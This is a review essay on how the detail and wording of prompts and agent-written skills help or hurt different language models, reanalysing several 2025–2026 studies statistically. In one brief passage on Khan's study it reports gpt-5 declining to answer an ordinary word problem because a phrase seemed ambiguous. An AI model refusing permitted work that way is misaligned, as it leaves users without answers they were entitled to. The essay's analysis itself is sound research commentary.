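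One problem shows how the rules could help. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. She has invited 16 people, so she needs 0.75 × 16 = 12 bags, which cost $24 at $2 each. With the step-by-step prompt, gpt-4o reduced the 16 guests to the 12 who would attend, then multiplied by 0.75 again and got 9 bags and $18. With the rules, it multiplied the 16 invited guests by 0.75 only once and got $24.

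The rules sometimes led gpt-5 to read problems too literally. In one problem, Suzy's phone is 1 year old, Ben's is "two times older" than Suzy's, and Brandon's is four times older than Ben's. The expected answer for Brandon's phone is 8 years, since most people take "two times older" to mean twice as old. gpt-5 took it to mean older by twice the age, which makes Ben's phone 1 + 2 = 3 years old. The same reading makes Brandon's phone 3 + 12 = 15 years old, and gpt-5 reached that figure in its working. But Khan records its answer as 12, which follows only if the model read the wording literally for Ben's phone and in the ordinary way for Brandon's (4 × 3). In another problem, gpt-5 declined to answer because it couldn't tell whether "the same price" meant the price per cup of lemonade or the day's total.

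### Testing both halves of the inversion

The gpt-4o half of the reversal depends on very few problems. Khan found four that gpt-4o solved with the rules but not with the step-by-step prompt. If no problems went the other way, two equally good prompts would still produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. Khan also attributes two of gpt-4o's three errors with the rules to the rules themselves. If the step-by-step prompt solved those two problems, the rules did better on six problems and worse on two, and a split at least that uneven is even more likely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.29). The advantage on gpt-4o-mini is only two problems.

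Khan's examples from gpt-4o are also weaker than they first appear, because only one of the four problems the paper describes, the gift-bag problem, clearly shows the rules preventing a mistake. On two others, gpt-4o reached the right answer with both prompts. The fourth asks for the next term of the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and gives a rule that doesn't fit those numbers. The expected answer is 18, which follows from the rule, and Khan counts 17 as an error even though it continues the sequence.

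The evidence from gpt-5 is much stronger. On the same 1,317 problems, it made 79 errors with the rules and 48 with the step-by-step prompt. That difference is at least 2.7 standard errors from zero, regardless of how many problems it got wrong with both prompts. But showing a crossover requires good evidence in both directions, and the gpt-4o result is too weak. Even if all four disagreements favored the rules, an exact version of the Gail–Simon test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

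Khan ran the full set of problems only on gpt-5, the model that showed the unexpected result. If gpt-4o's true scores with the two prompts are 97 and 93 percent, about 460 problems per prompt would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, so running the full set on gpt-4o would probably show whether the difference is real.

It is also unclear which model produced the gpt-5 results. Khan lists it as "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ten months after the date in that name. The name may be a mistake. Until someone repeats the test on an identified version, the better-supported half of the reversal rests on a model whose identity is uncertain.

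Even a confirmed reversal would be little evidence about the effect of detail itself, because both prompts ask for reasoning in steps and the longer one mainly adds prohibitions. Khan compares the result to human experts who do worse when they have to follow explicit steps, much as in the expertise reversal effect. But Khan traces two of the three gpt-5 errors in the paper to the ban on common sense, which makes some ordinary sentences ambiguous, and a person who obeyed the ban strictly might make the same errors. In the third, gpt-5 left out the second of two discounts on a shirt, which Khan attributes to a rigid reading of the rule about using only the numbers given. Khan suggests allowing common sense unless it conflicts with the problem, but didn't test that wording.

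### A demand for short answers

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) gave 1,485 problems from five benchmarks to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, looking for problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. On 115 problems (7.7 percent), models with up to 10 billion parameters outscored those with at least 70 billion by more than 5 points. The average gap on these problems was 28.4 points. Larger models did better on 715 problems, and most of the rest showed no clear difference between the two groups.

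Hakim suspected that writing at length leads large models away from correct answers. He tested this by giving the 115 problems to three small and four large models with three prompts. The control prompt was the original. The brief prompt asked for a short answer, such as a solution in under 50 words for a mathematics problem, and the last prompt asked for the answer alone.

| Models | Control | Brief | Answer only |
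|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 84.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| Large | 40.2 | 66.5 | 61.7 |

The prompt demanding brevity raised the large models' average by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' by 3.1. The large models cut their typical answer from 197 tokens to 78, while the small models shortened theirs by about 15 percent. Taken at face value, this is a crossover, since the large models did better with the brevity prompt and the small ones with the control.

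The way Hakim chose the problems could produce this pattern by itself. The 115 problems were ones that large models did badly on and small models did well on with the control prompt, and the experiment then used that prompt again as its baseline. The models always chose the most likely next token, so repeating the prompt should reproduce most of the same answers. Almost any new wording changes some answers, and most of those changes would raise the large models' score because they had mostly failed, and lower the small models' score because they had mostly succeeded. A prompt asking for only the answer also raised the large models' score and lowered the small models' score.

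A tester could estimate the size of this effect by rewording the control prompt without asking for brevity. Running the brevity prompt on the other 1,370 problems would show whether it makes large models less accurate on them. Hakim did neither, so the study gives no reason to ask large models for short answers in general.

The brief prompts also changed the format of the answers. For the 68 multiple-choice problems, the control prompt gave the question followed by the word "Answer". The brief prompt asked for the letter of the chosen option and a one-sentence explanation. The marking program looked for a letter and marked a reply wrong if it found no clear choice. A large model that explained the right answer in its own words could therefore fail with the control prompt and pass with the brief one.

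The results from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fit this explanation. The control prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the supposedly brief prompt allowed ten words and asked for a reason, so it invited a longer answer. The small models' lead went from 23.5 points with the control prompt to 24.3 with the brief one. On the two easier sets of multiple-choice questions, where the brief prompt asked for a letter and the control did not, the lead fell from 71.4 to 18.8 points and from 56.0 to 21.6. Hakim instead argues that reading questions need elaboration, which a length limit cuts short.

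The reversal in Hakim's title is a change in which models score higher. On mathematics problems, small models led by 13.1 points with the control prompt, and large models led by 7.7 with the brief one. On science questions, a 27.3-point lead for small models became a 15.9-point lead for large ones. The results cover 13 mathematics problems and 11 science questions, so the 7.7-point lead amounts to one problem. The reversal also doesn't establish a crossover, because both groups could have improved with the brief prompt, the large models by more.

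The division between small and large models is unclear. Hakim reports comparing ten small models with eleven large ones, but the paper lists only four models with at least 70 billion parameters. Two of the four "large" models in the experiment have 32 and 67 billion, both below the paper's threshold.

The study tests prompts that shorten a model's replies, so it doesn't show whether large models do better with terse guidance. Hakim's brief prompt for mathematics actually contains more instructions than the control, since it adds a word limit and specifies which steps to show. A terse skill, by contrast, gives the model less to read. A developer can vary the two separately, for example by giving an agent a page of instructions and asking for a one-line reply. The risks also differ, since the model may lose reasoning it needs when the reply is cut and information when the instructions are.

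OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises developers to check whether old instructions to be concise are still useful, because the newer model is more concise by default and such instructions can make its answers too short.

### Thinking step by step

Asking a model to think step by step has been studied for longer than either of these prompts. It is meant to elicit a *chain of thought*, the reasoning steps a model writes out before its answer. In 2022, researchers at Google found that showing models worked examples of such reasoning improved answers only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but faulty steps and often did worse than when they answered directly.

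The pattern was less regular in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023). Step-by-step prompts raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on two tests of abstract reasoning, but the accuracy of GPT-4, a stronger model, and Alpaca-LoRA, a small open one, stayed the same or fell slightly. All three models did worse on a multiple-choice version of one test.

A model may also ignore a request to reason before answering. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) describes adding "Let's think step by step" to questions for GPT-4. Sometimes the model reasoned first, but at other times it gave no reasoning or added it after the answer. A stricter prompt made it give reasons first, but its results were still worse than with no request for reasoning.

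Khan's figures suggest that a stronger model benefits less from the step-by-step prompt. On the same 100 problems, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o each solved five more with the prompt than with the bare question. gpt-5 solved two more, but it had only three errors to correct. Researchers at the Wharton School reported in 2025 that asking reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, to think step by step brought at most marginal gains in accuracy and made responses slower.

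Many current models reason without being asked. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 answer easy questions directly and think more when a question is harder or when developers raise the effort setting. Asking them to reason through a harder question is therefore redundant.

### One model before and after instruction training

The clearest reversal with step-by-step prompts comes from small coding models. *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a *base* version trained only to continue text and an *instruction-tuned* version trained further to follow requests. Each version attempted the programming problems in HumanEval with and without a one-line comment asking it to think step by step. The table gives the percentage solved.

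| Version | Parameters | No request | Step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.5 billion | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
| Base | 7 billion | 17.7 | 34.1 | +16.5 |
| Base | 14 billion | 15.9 | 44.5 | +28.7 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1.5 billion | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 7 billion | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| Instruction-tuned | 14 billion | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the same comment helped the base version and harmed the instruction-tuned one, which is a case of negative transfer. Both effects are statistically significant (p < 0.001 for each), which gives the strong evidence in both directions that a crossover requires. The comment was compared with no comment, so the reversal concerns whether to include it at all.

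Part of the harm came from outputs reaching the length limit, which Ghoshal and colleagues set at 512 tokens. With the comment, the instruction-tuned model's average output grew from 227 tokens to 339, and the share that reached the limit without complete code rose from 1.2 to 9.1 percent. None of those outputs passed. The researchers estimate that this accounts for about a third of the loss, which a higher limit might recover. The rest has another cause, because the success rate among outputs that did fit also fell, from 66.7 to 52.3 percent.

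With the comment, the base model's outputs averaged 253 tokens, down from 317. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that this model treats the comment as ordinary documentation, which often precedes code, while the instruction-tuned model treats it as an order to explain itself. Without the comment, nearly half of the base model's outputs reached the limit unfinished, so the gain of 13.4 points is partly due to how badly the setup suited that model.

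The comment's effect doesn't change steadily with capability. On HumanEval, it helped the weaker small version and harmed the stronger one, but had no significant effect on the instruction-tuned models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which are stronger still. On MBPP, a set of 500 simpler problems, the two small versions' unassisted scores are much closer, at 43.8 percent for the base model and 50.2 percent for the instruction-tuned one. The comment still raised the base model's score by 4.0 points and lowered the instruction-tuned model's by 3.6, and each change is significant by itself.

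Other model families with similar scores responded differently to the comment. Without it, the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder base model solved 9.1 percent of HumanEval, close to Qwen's 9.8 percent. With it, DeepSeek's score fell 2.4 points, while Qwen's rose 13.4. DeepSeek's drop could be chance, but the difference between the two models' responses is about 3 standard errors from zero. DeepSeek's instruction-tuned version also started close to Qwen's, at 67.7 percent, and the comment barely changed its score or output length. The 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama base model scored 6.7 points lower with the comment (p = 0.022).

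These comparisons support the claim that the best prompt can depend on the individual model. Knowing that a small coding model solves about 10 percent of HumanEval unaided would not tell a developer whether to ask it to think step by step. Knowing how it was trained might help, but the two versions of Qwen also received the prompts in different formats, which may explain some of the difference between them. The evidence covers one short instruction and mostly very small models. In the one family tested at several sizes, the harm disappeared by 7 billion parameters.

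Ghoshal and colleagues tried eleven one-line comments and tested whether a small classifier could choose a prompt for each problem by reading the model's internal activity. In eight combinations of model and benchmark, the classifier's choices never scored higher than using the single best option for that model on every problem (which could be no comment at all), and in one combination they scored significantly lower.

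### What developers advise

Model developers see far more use of their models than any of these studies cover, and they mostly recommend shorter guidance for newer models. In a passage quoted by gu-log (2026), OpenAI says that old prompts spell out too much of the process because earlier models needed help to stay on track. OpenAI warns that the same instructions can add noise or make answers mechanical with GPT-5.5.

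Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80 percent of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on coding tests. Anthropic replaced a rule to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line, with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code. The company says older models wrote many incorrect comments without the strict rule, so it accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong.

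This account resembles a crossover, but Anthropic gives no scores for older models with the shorter text. "No measurable loss" means only that the newer models did about as well without the removed instructions. Anthropic also moved some of the detail elsewhere, such as the guidance on reviewing and checking code, which became separate skills that the agent loads when it needs them.

OpenAI reports better results for GPT-5.6. In a sample of its internal coding-agent tests, setups with leaner instructions scored roughly 10 to 15 percent higher and used 41 to 66 percent fewer tokens. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and tells developers to remove one group of instructions at a time and test again. It mostly suggests cutting repeated instructions, unneeded examples and irrelevant tools, and it recommends keeping examples that correct a measured weakness. These cuts are less likely to remove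 useful content than the condensing Xu and Wu tested on GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports no test of the leaner instructions on a weaker model, so its figures can't establish a reversal either.

Newer models don't always need shorter instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers sample prompts of a hundred words or more to correct particular habits, such as stopping to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessors at following long instructions, but more sensitive to what they contain. An unclear or conflicting line in a skill file may make it stop work early, so OpenAI strongly recommends checking such files. Contradictory guidance could therefore do more harm to a model that follows instructions closely than to one that often overlooks them.

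There is less advice about smaller models. Anthropic suggests a different question for each of its three model lines when testing a skill, such as whether the skill gives enough guidance for Haiku, the smallest, and whether it avoids explaining too much for Opus. Yet Anthropic's prompting guide also lists early stopping in long agent prompts among the things to adjust for Haiku 5.5, and some of the smaller models in the simulated house had trouble with long skills. OpenAI's recent guides give the same prompting advice for a whole model family, although the GPT-6 guide tells developers to test the advice on their chosen model because it comes from experience with Astra.

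Developers usually change the model, the tools and the instructions together, and they rarely publish the scores behind their advice. Their experience is a good source of ideas about what to cut, but it doesn't show the effect of a prompt's detail on its own. Anthropic tells readers to treat a technique described for a particular model as measured on that model, and to check it again before using it on another.

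Anthropic also ties the level of detail to the task. For a database migration, where one wrong step can do damage, it recommends giving the exact command and forbidding changes to it. For a code review, where many approaches work, it recommends general directions. If that advice is right, the same strong model would do better with detailed guidance on the migration and terse guidance on the review, and averaging the results across both tasks could hide the difference.

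## Instructions written from one model's experience and used by others

In the tests above, researchers prepared the texts that every receiver got for the comparison. Developers increasingly let agents write skills. One model attempts some tasks, a writer model studies the records of those attempts and turns the lessons into a skill, and a receiver uses the skill on new tasks. The same model can also do all three jobs. When several models write skills and several models use them, the results form a table with a column for each skill and a row for each receiver.

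### Splitting the table into three effects

Statisticians write each gain in such a table as a sum:

u(a, r) = m + A(a) + R(r) + I(a, r)

Here m is the average gain over the whole table. The artefact effect A(a) is the difference between the average for skill a and m, and the receiver effect R(r) is the difference between the average for receiver r and m. The interaction I(a, r) is whatever remains. When a tester compares skills a and b for one receiver, m and R(r) cancel:

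D(r) = A(a) − A(b) + I(a, r) − I(b, r)

A receiver effect therefore makes some models gain more than others but can't change which skill is better. For the better skill to differ between models, the interactions between skill and receiver must be large enough to outweigh the difference between the two skills' averages.

The split measures the effect of a text only if every receiver in a column gets the same text. Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) met this condition in *WikiSkill*. Their system has a model attempt training tasks, records its errors and successful strategies in a wiki, and proposes changes to its skills. It keeps a change only if the score on separate tasks goes up. They ran the process three times for each source model and gave the resulting skills, unedited, to other models. The table shows the average gains on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing.

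| Receiver | Score alone | Qwen-4B's skills | Qwen-27B's skills | Gemini's skills | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6 | +6.5 | +18.4 | +8.4 | +11.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3 | +0.7 | +26.2 | +24.5 | +17.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | −0.2 | +40.9 | +35.2 | +25.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | −11.2 | +23.7 | +20.5 | +11.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5 | −32.4 | +12.9 | +26.1 | +2.2 |
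| Average gain | | −7.3 | +24.4 | +22.9 | +13.3 |

The overall average gain is 13.3 points. Skills written from Qwen-4B's experience produce gains 20.7 points below that average, and Gemini gains 11.1 points less than the average receiver. If these two effects simply added together, Gemini would lose 18.5 points when using Qwen-4B's skills (13.3 − 20.7 − 11.1 = −18.5). It actually lost 32.4 points, so the interaction between the two models accounts for the additional 13.9-point loss.

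Each effect's share of the variation comes from squaring the effect and adding the squares over all 15 cells. The choice of skill accounts for 64 percent, the receiver for 18 percent, and the interaction for the other 18 percent, which includes any noise. These shares depend on what the tester measures. With raw scores instead of gains, the receiver's share rises to 43 percent, because receivers also differ in how well they score alone. The interaction itself doesn't change, but its share falls to 13 percent.

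Even an 18 percent share overstates how much the best skill set depends on the receiver. All five receivers did worst with Qwen-4B's skills, and about five sixths of the interaction comes from differences in how much worse they did. The order reverses only between the other two skill sets. Gemini scored 13.2 points higher with its own skills than with Qwen-27B's, while the other four receivers scored 1.7 to 10.0 points higher with Qwen-27B's. That comparison accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in gains. The reversal would be significant on the Gail–Simon test for five receivers if each score came from about 170 independent trials, or 57 tasks with each of the three skill sets.

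The same calculation gives different results on three other benchmarks that Tang and colleagues used. The second column is the standard deviation of the 15 gains, and the other columns are percentages of the variation.

| Benchmark | Spread of gains (points) | Skill | Receiver | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 18.2 | 64 | 18 | 18 |
| Mathematics | 5.7 | 5 | 50 | 45 |
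| Web search | 4.8 | 3 | 78 | 19 |
| Questions about long documents | 5.3 | 10 | 68 | 22 |

On mathematics, the three sources' skills were almost equally useful on average (31 to 34 points), so modest interactions make up nearly half of a much smaller total. In one apparent reversal, Qwen-4B scored 12.9 points higher with Gemini's skills than with its own, while Gemma scored 11.3 points higher with Qwen-4B's than with Gemini's. But this is the most lopsided of 30 possible comparisons between two skills and two receivers, so chance may explain much of it.

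### When a weak model's skill hurts a strong one

The largest negative transfer in the spreadsheet table, and one of the best explained, occurred when Gemini used Qwen-4B's skills and its score fell from 50.5 to 18.1 percent. Tang and colleagues traced the drop to two features of the text. The skills contained workarounds for Qwen-4B's difficulties, such as keeping Python commands to a single line, which stopped Gemini from writing complete scripts. They also split the diagnosis of problems into many small steps, so Gemini sometimes ran out of permitted actions before finishing. In theory, instructions can hurt a model in both ways, by replacing a better method or by using up its steps.

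The same skills raised Qwen-4B's own score by 6.5 points, while Gemini did much worse with them than with no skills, so the two models need different choices if using no skill is an option. But Qwen-4B scored even higher with skills from either of the other sources, so the workarounds weren't the best guidance even for the model that needed them.

On questions about long documents, the pattern reversed. Qwen-4B's skills lowered its own score from 30.2 to 28.5 percent and raised Qwen-27B's from 42.1 to 52.9 percent. The skills described a multi-step search procedure. Tang and colleagues report that smaller models lost track of it in the long text and went back to their usual way of reading, while stronger models carried it out. The 1.7-point loss could easily be chance, but the 10.8-point gain means a weak model wrote a useful procedure that it couldn't use itself.

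### A larger table with different texts in each column

Huang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with six receivers, five writers and five kinds of task: household tasks, spreadsheets, software repair, web search and tool calls. Each receiver first attempted a set of training tasks. A writer then extracted up to three lessons from each attempt and merged them in stages into one skill of at most 3,000 characters. The receiver used that skill to attempt each new task three times.

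The skills lowered the score in 37 of the 150 combinations, or 25 percent. The share ranged from 13 percent for spreadsheets and software repair to 47 percent for household tasks. Models that performed well did not always write useful skills. GPT-5.4 had the highest unassisted score on spreadsheets, but its skills produced the lowest average gain there (1.7 points), while those of the small Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite produced the highest (5.9).

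Many of the 37 losses could be noise. The percentages imply that each score comes from 402 to 750 runs, and if those runs are independent, no loss is more than 1.8 standard errors from zero. If every skill truly raised every score by 2.3 points, the average gain across the whole table, chance would still make about a fifth of the results negative. The 25 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that a quarter of the pairings are harmful.

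The bigger problem for questions about ranking is that the texts within each column differ. Each writer worked from the receiver's own attempts, so the column for GPT-5.4 as writer holds six different skills for each kind of task. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 gained 14.0 points from Gemini-3.1-Pro's skill and 6.3 from Qwen3.5-35B's, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite gained 1.5 and 7.3. The order of the two writers reverses, and each difference is more than two standard errors from zero, but the comparison involves four skills, and neither receiver tried the ones written for the other. Gemini-3.1-Pro may simply have learned more from GPT-5.4's attempts, and Qwen3.5-35B more from Flash-Lite's.

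GPT-5.4 gained an average of 4.9 points on household tasks and Qwen3.5-9B lost an average of 1.7, but the two models had used different skills. The project page overlooks this distinction when it contrasts the two results and concludes that "the same skill becomes useful or harmful depending on who consumes it".

#### The test with fixed texts

A smaller experiment by Huang and colleagues does keep the text the same for every receiver. They took two spreadsheet skills that GPT-5.4-mini had written, one from GPT-5.4's attempts and one from Qwen3.5-9B's. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest and lowest unassisted scores of the six receivers. All six then used both skills.

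The skill written from GPT-5.4's attempts helped every model that used it, though unequally, adding 1.8 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro and as many as 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B. The skill written from Qwen-9B's attempts lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points, hurt some other models, and modestly helped the rest. These losses are negative transfer, though a 2-point loss could be chance.

A crossover would require some receiver to do better with the second skill than with the first. Huang and colleagues describe the second skill's results as mixed without saying whether that happened. Qwen-9B is the obvious candidate, since the second skill came from its own mistakes, and it gained 3.2 points from that skill in the main table. The first skill gave every receiver at least 1.8 points, so unless the scores changed between the two experiments, Qwen-9B did at most 1.4 points better with its own skill, which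 is less than one standard error. GPT-5.4 did about 11 points better with the first skill, judging by its 9.0-point gain in the main table.

Huang and colleagues also compared how GPT-5.4 and Qwen-9B worked with and without skills. With skills, GPT-5.4 more often calculated results in Python and wrote in the final values instead of leaving formulas in the cells. Qwen-9B switched from simple table operations to more complicated edits. Those edits preserved the workbook's structure better, but Qwen-9B made more mistakes carrying them out.

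### Judging a skill from its text

How useful a skill is seems to depend partly on which model uses it. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to judge which skill in each of 151 pairs would lead to better performance. Both skills in a pair were written for the same receiver and kind of task, and the judge saw a description of the task but not the name of the receiver. It picked the better skill 46.4 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and only 15.8 percent of the time when the gains differed by at least 5 points.

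The researchers then had GPT-5.4 study pairs with large differences and suggest what set the better skills apart. They kept three of its seven suggestions. Better skills explained why attempts fail, gave specific steps that named the tools and objects involved, and ruled out particular risky actions. With these criteria, the judge was right 73.8 percent of the time.

One pair of spreadsheet skills shows what the judge missed. The better one raised GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points. It warned that nothing in the test environment recalculates formulas, so the agent should work out each value and write it in. The other raised the score by 4.3 points and gave sensible general advice, such as "resolve the contract before coding". An unaided judge could easily prefer the second because it reads like good professional practice.

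The improvement to 73.8 percent probably overstates how useful the criteria are, because they came from the same collection of pairs used to test them. A better test is whether they help a writer produce new skills. When Huang and colleagues added the criteria to the writer's instructions, the average score rose in all nine combinations of receiver and task they tried, by 1.55 points overall. Criteria that GPT-5.4 proposed without access to any results, such as clarity, completeness and conciseness, lowered the average by 0.59 points.

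These results suggest that skills differ in general quality, and that fluent writing is a poor sign of it. A judge that isn't told which model will receive a skill must give the same answer for every receiver. If most rankings reversed from one model to another, the judge could be right nearly three quarters of the time only by learning which receiver each pair was for. A fact about the environment, like the missing recalculation, is also true whichever model reads it. But we can't estimate how often rankings reverse from the judge's accuracy, because each pair had results from only one receiver, and the judge's errors could come from real reversals, poor judgement or noise. Some pairs differed by barely more than half a point, so chance decided which skill counted as better.

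A skill's general quality also seems to lie in its content. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite one skill as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and ordinary prose. The format made no detectable difference to any of six receivers, but changing the writer made a significant difference to five of them. This agrees with Xu and Wu's finding that having a skill mattered far more than how it was presented.

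*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison across receiving models, using skills for office and software work. Its 13 models received either skills that people had written for particular uses or broader reference guides that a language model had written. The two texts for a given skill were the same for every model. For databases, the human-written skill covered only how to turn an unfamiliar database into structured data, while the generated one covered queries, optimisation and several ways of connecting from Python.

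Twelve of the 13 models completed more tasks with the generated skills, including GPT-5.4, which solved 47.6 percent of tasks without them, and Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 15.7 percent. The exception, GPT-oss-20B, did 0.7 points worse. We would expect this pattern if the same ranking of guidance held for every model. The results are less consistent when partly completed tasks earn credit. On that measure, nine models did better with the generated skills, one tied and three did worse, including GPT-5.4, which dropped 1.9 points. These results are also averages over many skills, so an individual skill may still help some models and hurt others.

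### Whose experience makes the best skills

The two fixed-text experiments on spreadsheets suggest that weak models are poor sources of skills for strong ones. In another part of their study, however, Belikova and colleagues found that weaker source models generally gave better results. When models used skills based on a single other model's attempts, test accuracy ranged from 36.0 to 59.4 percent. With skills based on several models' attempts, it reached 73.1 percent. Belikova and colleagues suggest that imperfect attempts contain more useful lessons.

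Huang and colleagues tested that idea by varying the share of successes among the attempts a writer worked from. Failures helped in some settings, such as household tasks, where skills based mostly on failed attempts did best, perhaps because failures reveal invalid commands and dead ends. But skills based only on failures did worst on every kind of task. A weak model's errors seem useful when they reveal something about the task, and harmful when the skill turns them into workarounds that only the weak model needs. Qwen-4B's skills fit this account, since they transferred well on mathematics and badly on spreadsheets.

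Being a good source of attempts is also different from being a good writer of instructions. In *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) had models write a strategy for each of three example questions and combine the strategies into one general prompt, without seeing the correct answers. They then tested the prompts on other models, using 23 kinds of reasoning problem. Prompts by small models such as Llama 3.1 8B were generally less effective and sometimes lowered the receiving model's score, while prompts by the largest models helped receiving models from several companies. Stronger models wrote better prompts here, which also suggests that the prompts rank similarly across many receiving models.

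Prompts written by GPT-4o raised the scores of Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters by 7.9, 5.3 and 4.0 points, respectively. Chen, Huang and Chen conclude that smaller models benefit more from good prompts. But as a share of the points each model had left to gain, the gains were 21, 30 and 26 percent, so the smallest model benefited least. By either measure, all three models improved, and only the size of the gain differed.

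One of their results comes closer to a reversal. Prompts written by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking raised two Mistral models' scores by more than 8 points but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's. These prompts laid out structured strategies with many steps, which may have been too complicated for Flash Lite on problems such as following a series of swaps between objects. Flash Lite did better with its own prompts, which raised its score by 5.2 points. For a reversal, one of the Mistral models would also have to do better with Flash Thinking's prompts than with Flash Lite's, and Chen, Huang and Chen don't discuss that comparison.

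#### A model's own skills and borrowed ones

Swapping skills between two models is a simple way to isolate the interaction. Each skill is used once by its own model and once by the other, so artefact and receiver effects cancel out of the average advantage of using one's own skill. Any advantage that remains must come from the interaction or from noise. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) reports a swap between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Borrowed skills beat no skill in 11 of 12 cases, by 4.2 points on average, but each model's own skills did better still on average.

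Two models can do better on average with their own skills even when only one of them benefits, as the WikiSkill spreadsheet results show. Qwen-27B and Gemini show a crossover, since each does better with its own skills than with the other's, by 5.7 and 13.2 points. For Qwen-4B and Gemini, the average advantage of own skills is much larger, at 28.3 points, but there is no crossover. Gemini scores 58.5 points higher with its own skills, while Qwen-4B scores 1.9 points higher with Gemini's.

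Skills optimised for one model may also do little for others. In *SKILL.PNG* (2026), text skills optimised for a small Qwen model significantly raised the scores of three other models on only one benchmark, a set of search questions.

### Skills that do nothing for some models

*SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with skills for 118 tasks, some of them from SkillsBench. On average, a skill lowered a model's score on 15 percent of tasks and left it unchanged on another 17 percent. The share of tasks with lower scores ranged from 7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 25 percent for Qwen3-30B. On as many as 87 percent of tasks, at least one model gained nothing.

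The last figure is mostly a consequence of testing eight models, so it isn't strong evidence that a skill's usefulness depends on which model receives it. If each model independently had a 32 percent chance of gaining nothing from a skill, at least one of the eight would gain nothing on 95 percent of tasks. The observed figure is lower, as it would be if the failures were concentrated on certain tasks. The figure also comes from comparing each skill only with no skill, so it can't establish a crossover.

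In one case from the same study, a skill for making slides failed for a weak model. The skill recommends PptxGenJS, a library for use in JavaScript code. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 100 with the skill, but the smaller model Devstral Small mistook the library for a command-line program and repeatedly ran commands that didn't exist. Without the skill, Devstral Small used a Python library it already knew and scored 95. Chen and colleagues built a system to repair such mismatches by rewriting the skill for each model.

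Other collections of skills have helped every model tested. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on about 1,000 tasks based on published skills, and their scores rose by 5.5 to 22.1 points. Half of each score depended on following the skill's own conventions, such as a preferred command, which an agent without the skill could hardly guess. The largest gain was about four times the smallest, but each skill had only one version, so the results can't show whether weak and strong models would do best with different versions.

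Chen and colleagues found that scores varied about as much between harnesses as between models. With one scheduling skill, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 in a minimal harness and 0 in the OpenCode harness. OpenCode added long descriptions of its tools to the input, and the model then made a formatting error that left its output unreadable. Dong and colleagues point out that most published results pair each model with its own vendor's harness or test every model in just one. Each result therefore reflects a model and a harness together, and when one skill appears better for one model and a different skill for another, the difference may come from the harnesses. To separate the two effects, their benchmark runs the same 11 models in each of four harnesses, but they have not yet published its results.

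## Rewriting instructions to suit a particular model

Some systems rewrite guidance to suit one particular model. If the usefulness of a text depends on which model uses it, the rewritten text should lose much of its advantage with other models. If rewriting simply improves the text, other models should benefit too. The target model's score rises in both cases, so a tester also has to try the text on other models.

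### Patching skills for weaker models

Lan and colleagues gave weaker models published skills that already worked for a strong model. The tasks were 200 spreadsheet edits, 70 numerical questions about old US Treasury bulletins and 150 data-analysis questions. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks solved with no skill, then with the original skill and, for the weaker models, then with a skill patched for that model.

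| Model | Spreadsheets | Treasury questions | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (strong) | 59.0 → 67.5 | 52.9 → 57.1 | 82.0 → 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 → 39.5 → 51.5 | 21.4 → 14.3 → 30.0 | 77.3 → 81.3 → 86.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.5 → 25.5 → 48.5 | 17.1 → 8.6 → 18.6 | 74.7 → 68.7 → 80.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (strong) | 55.0 → 59.5 | not tested | 72.7 → 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 → 15.5 → 26.0 | not tested | not tested |
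| Qwen3.5-2B | not tested | not tested | 19.3 → 7.3 → 22.0 |

There was a crossover between using a skill and not using one. The original skills helped the strong models in all five settings, but in six of eight settings the weak models did worse with them than with no skill.

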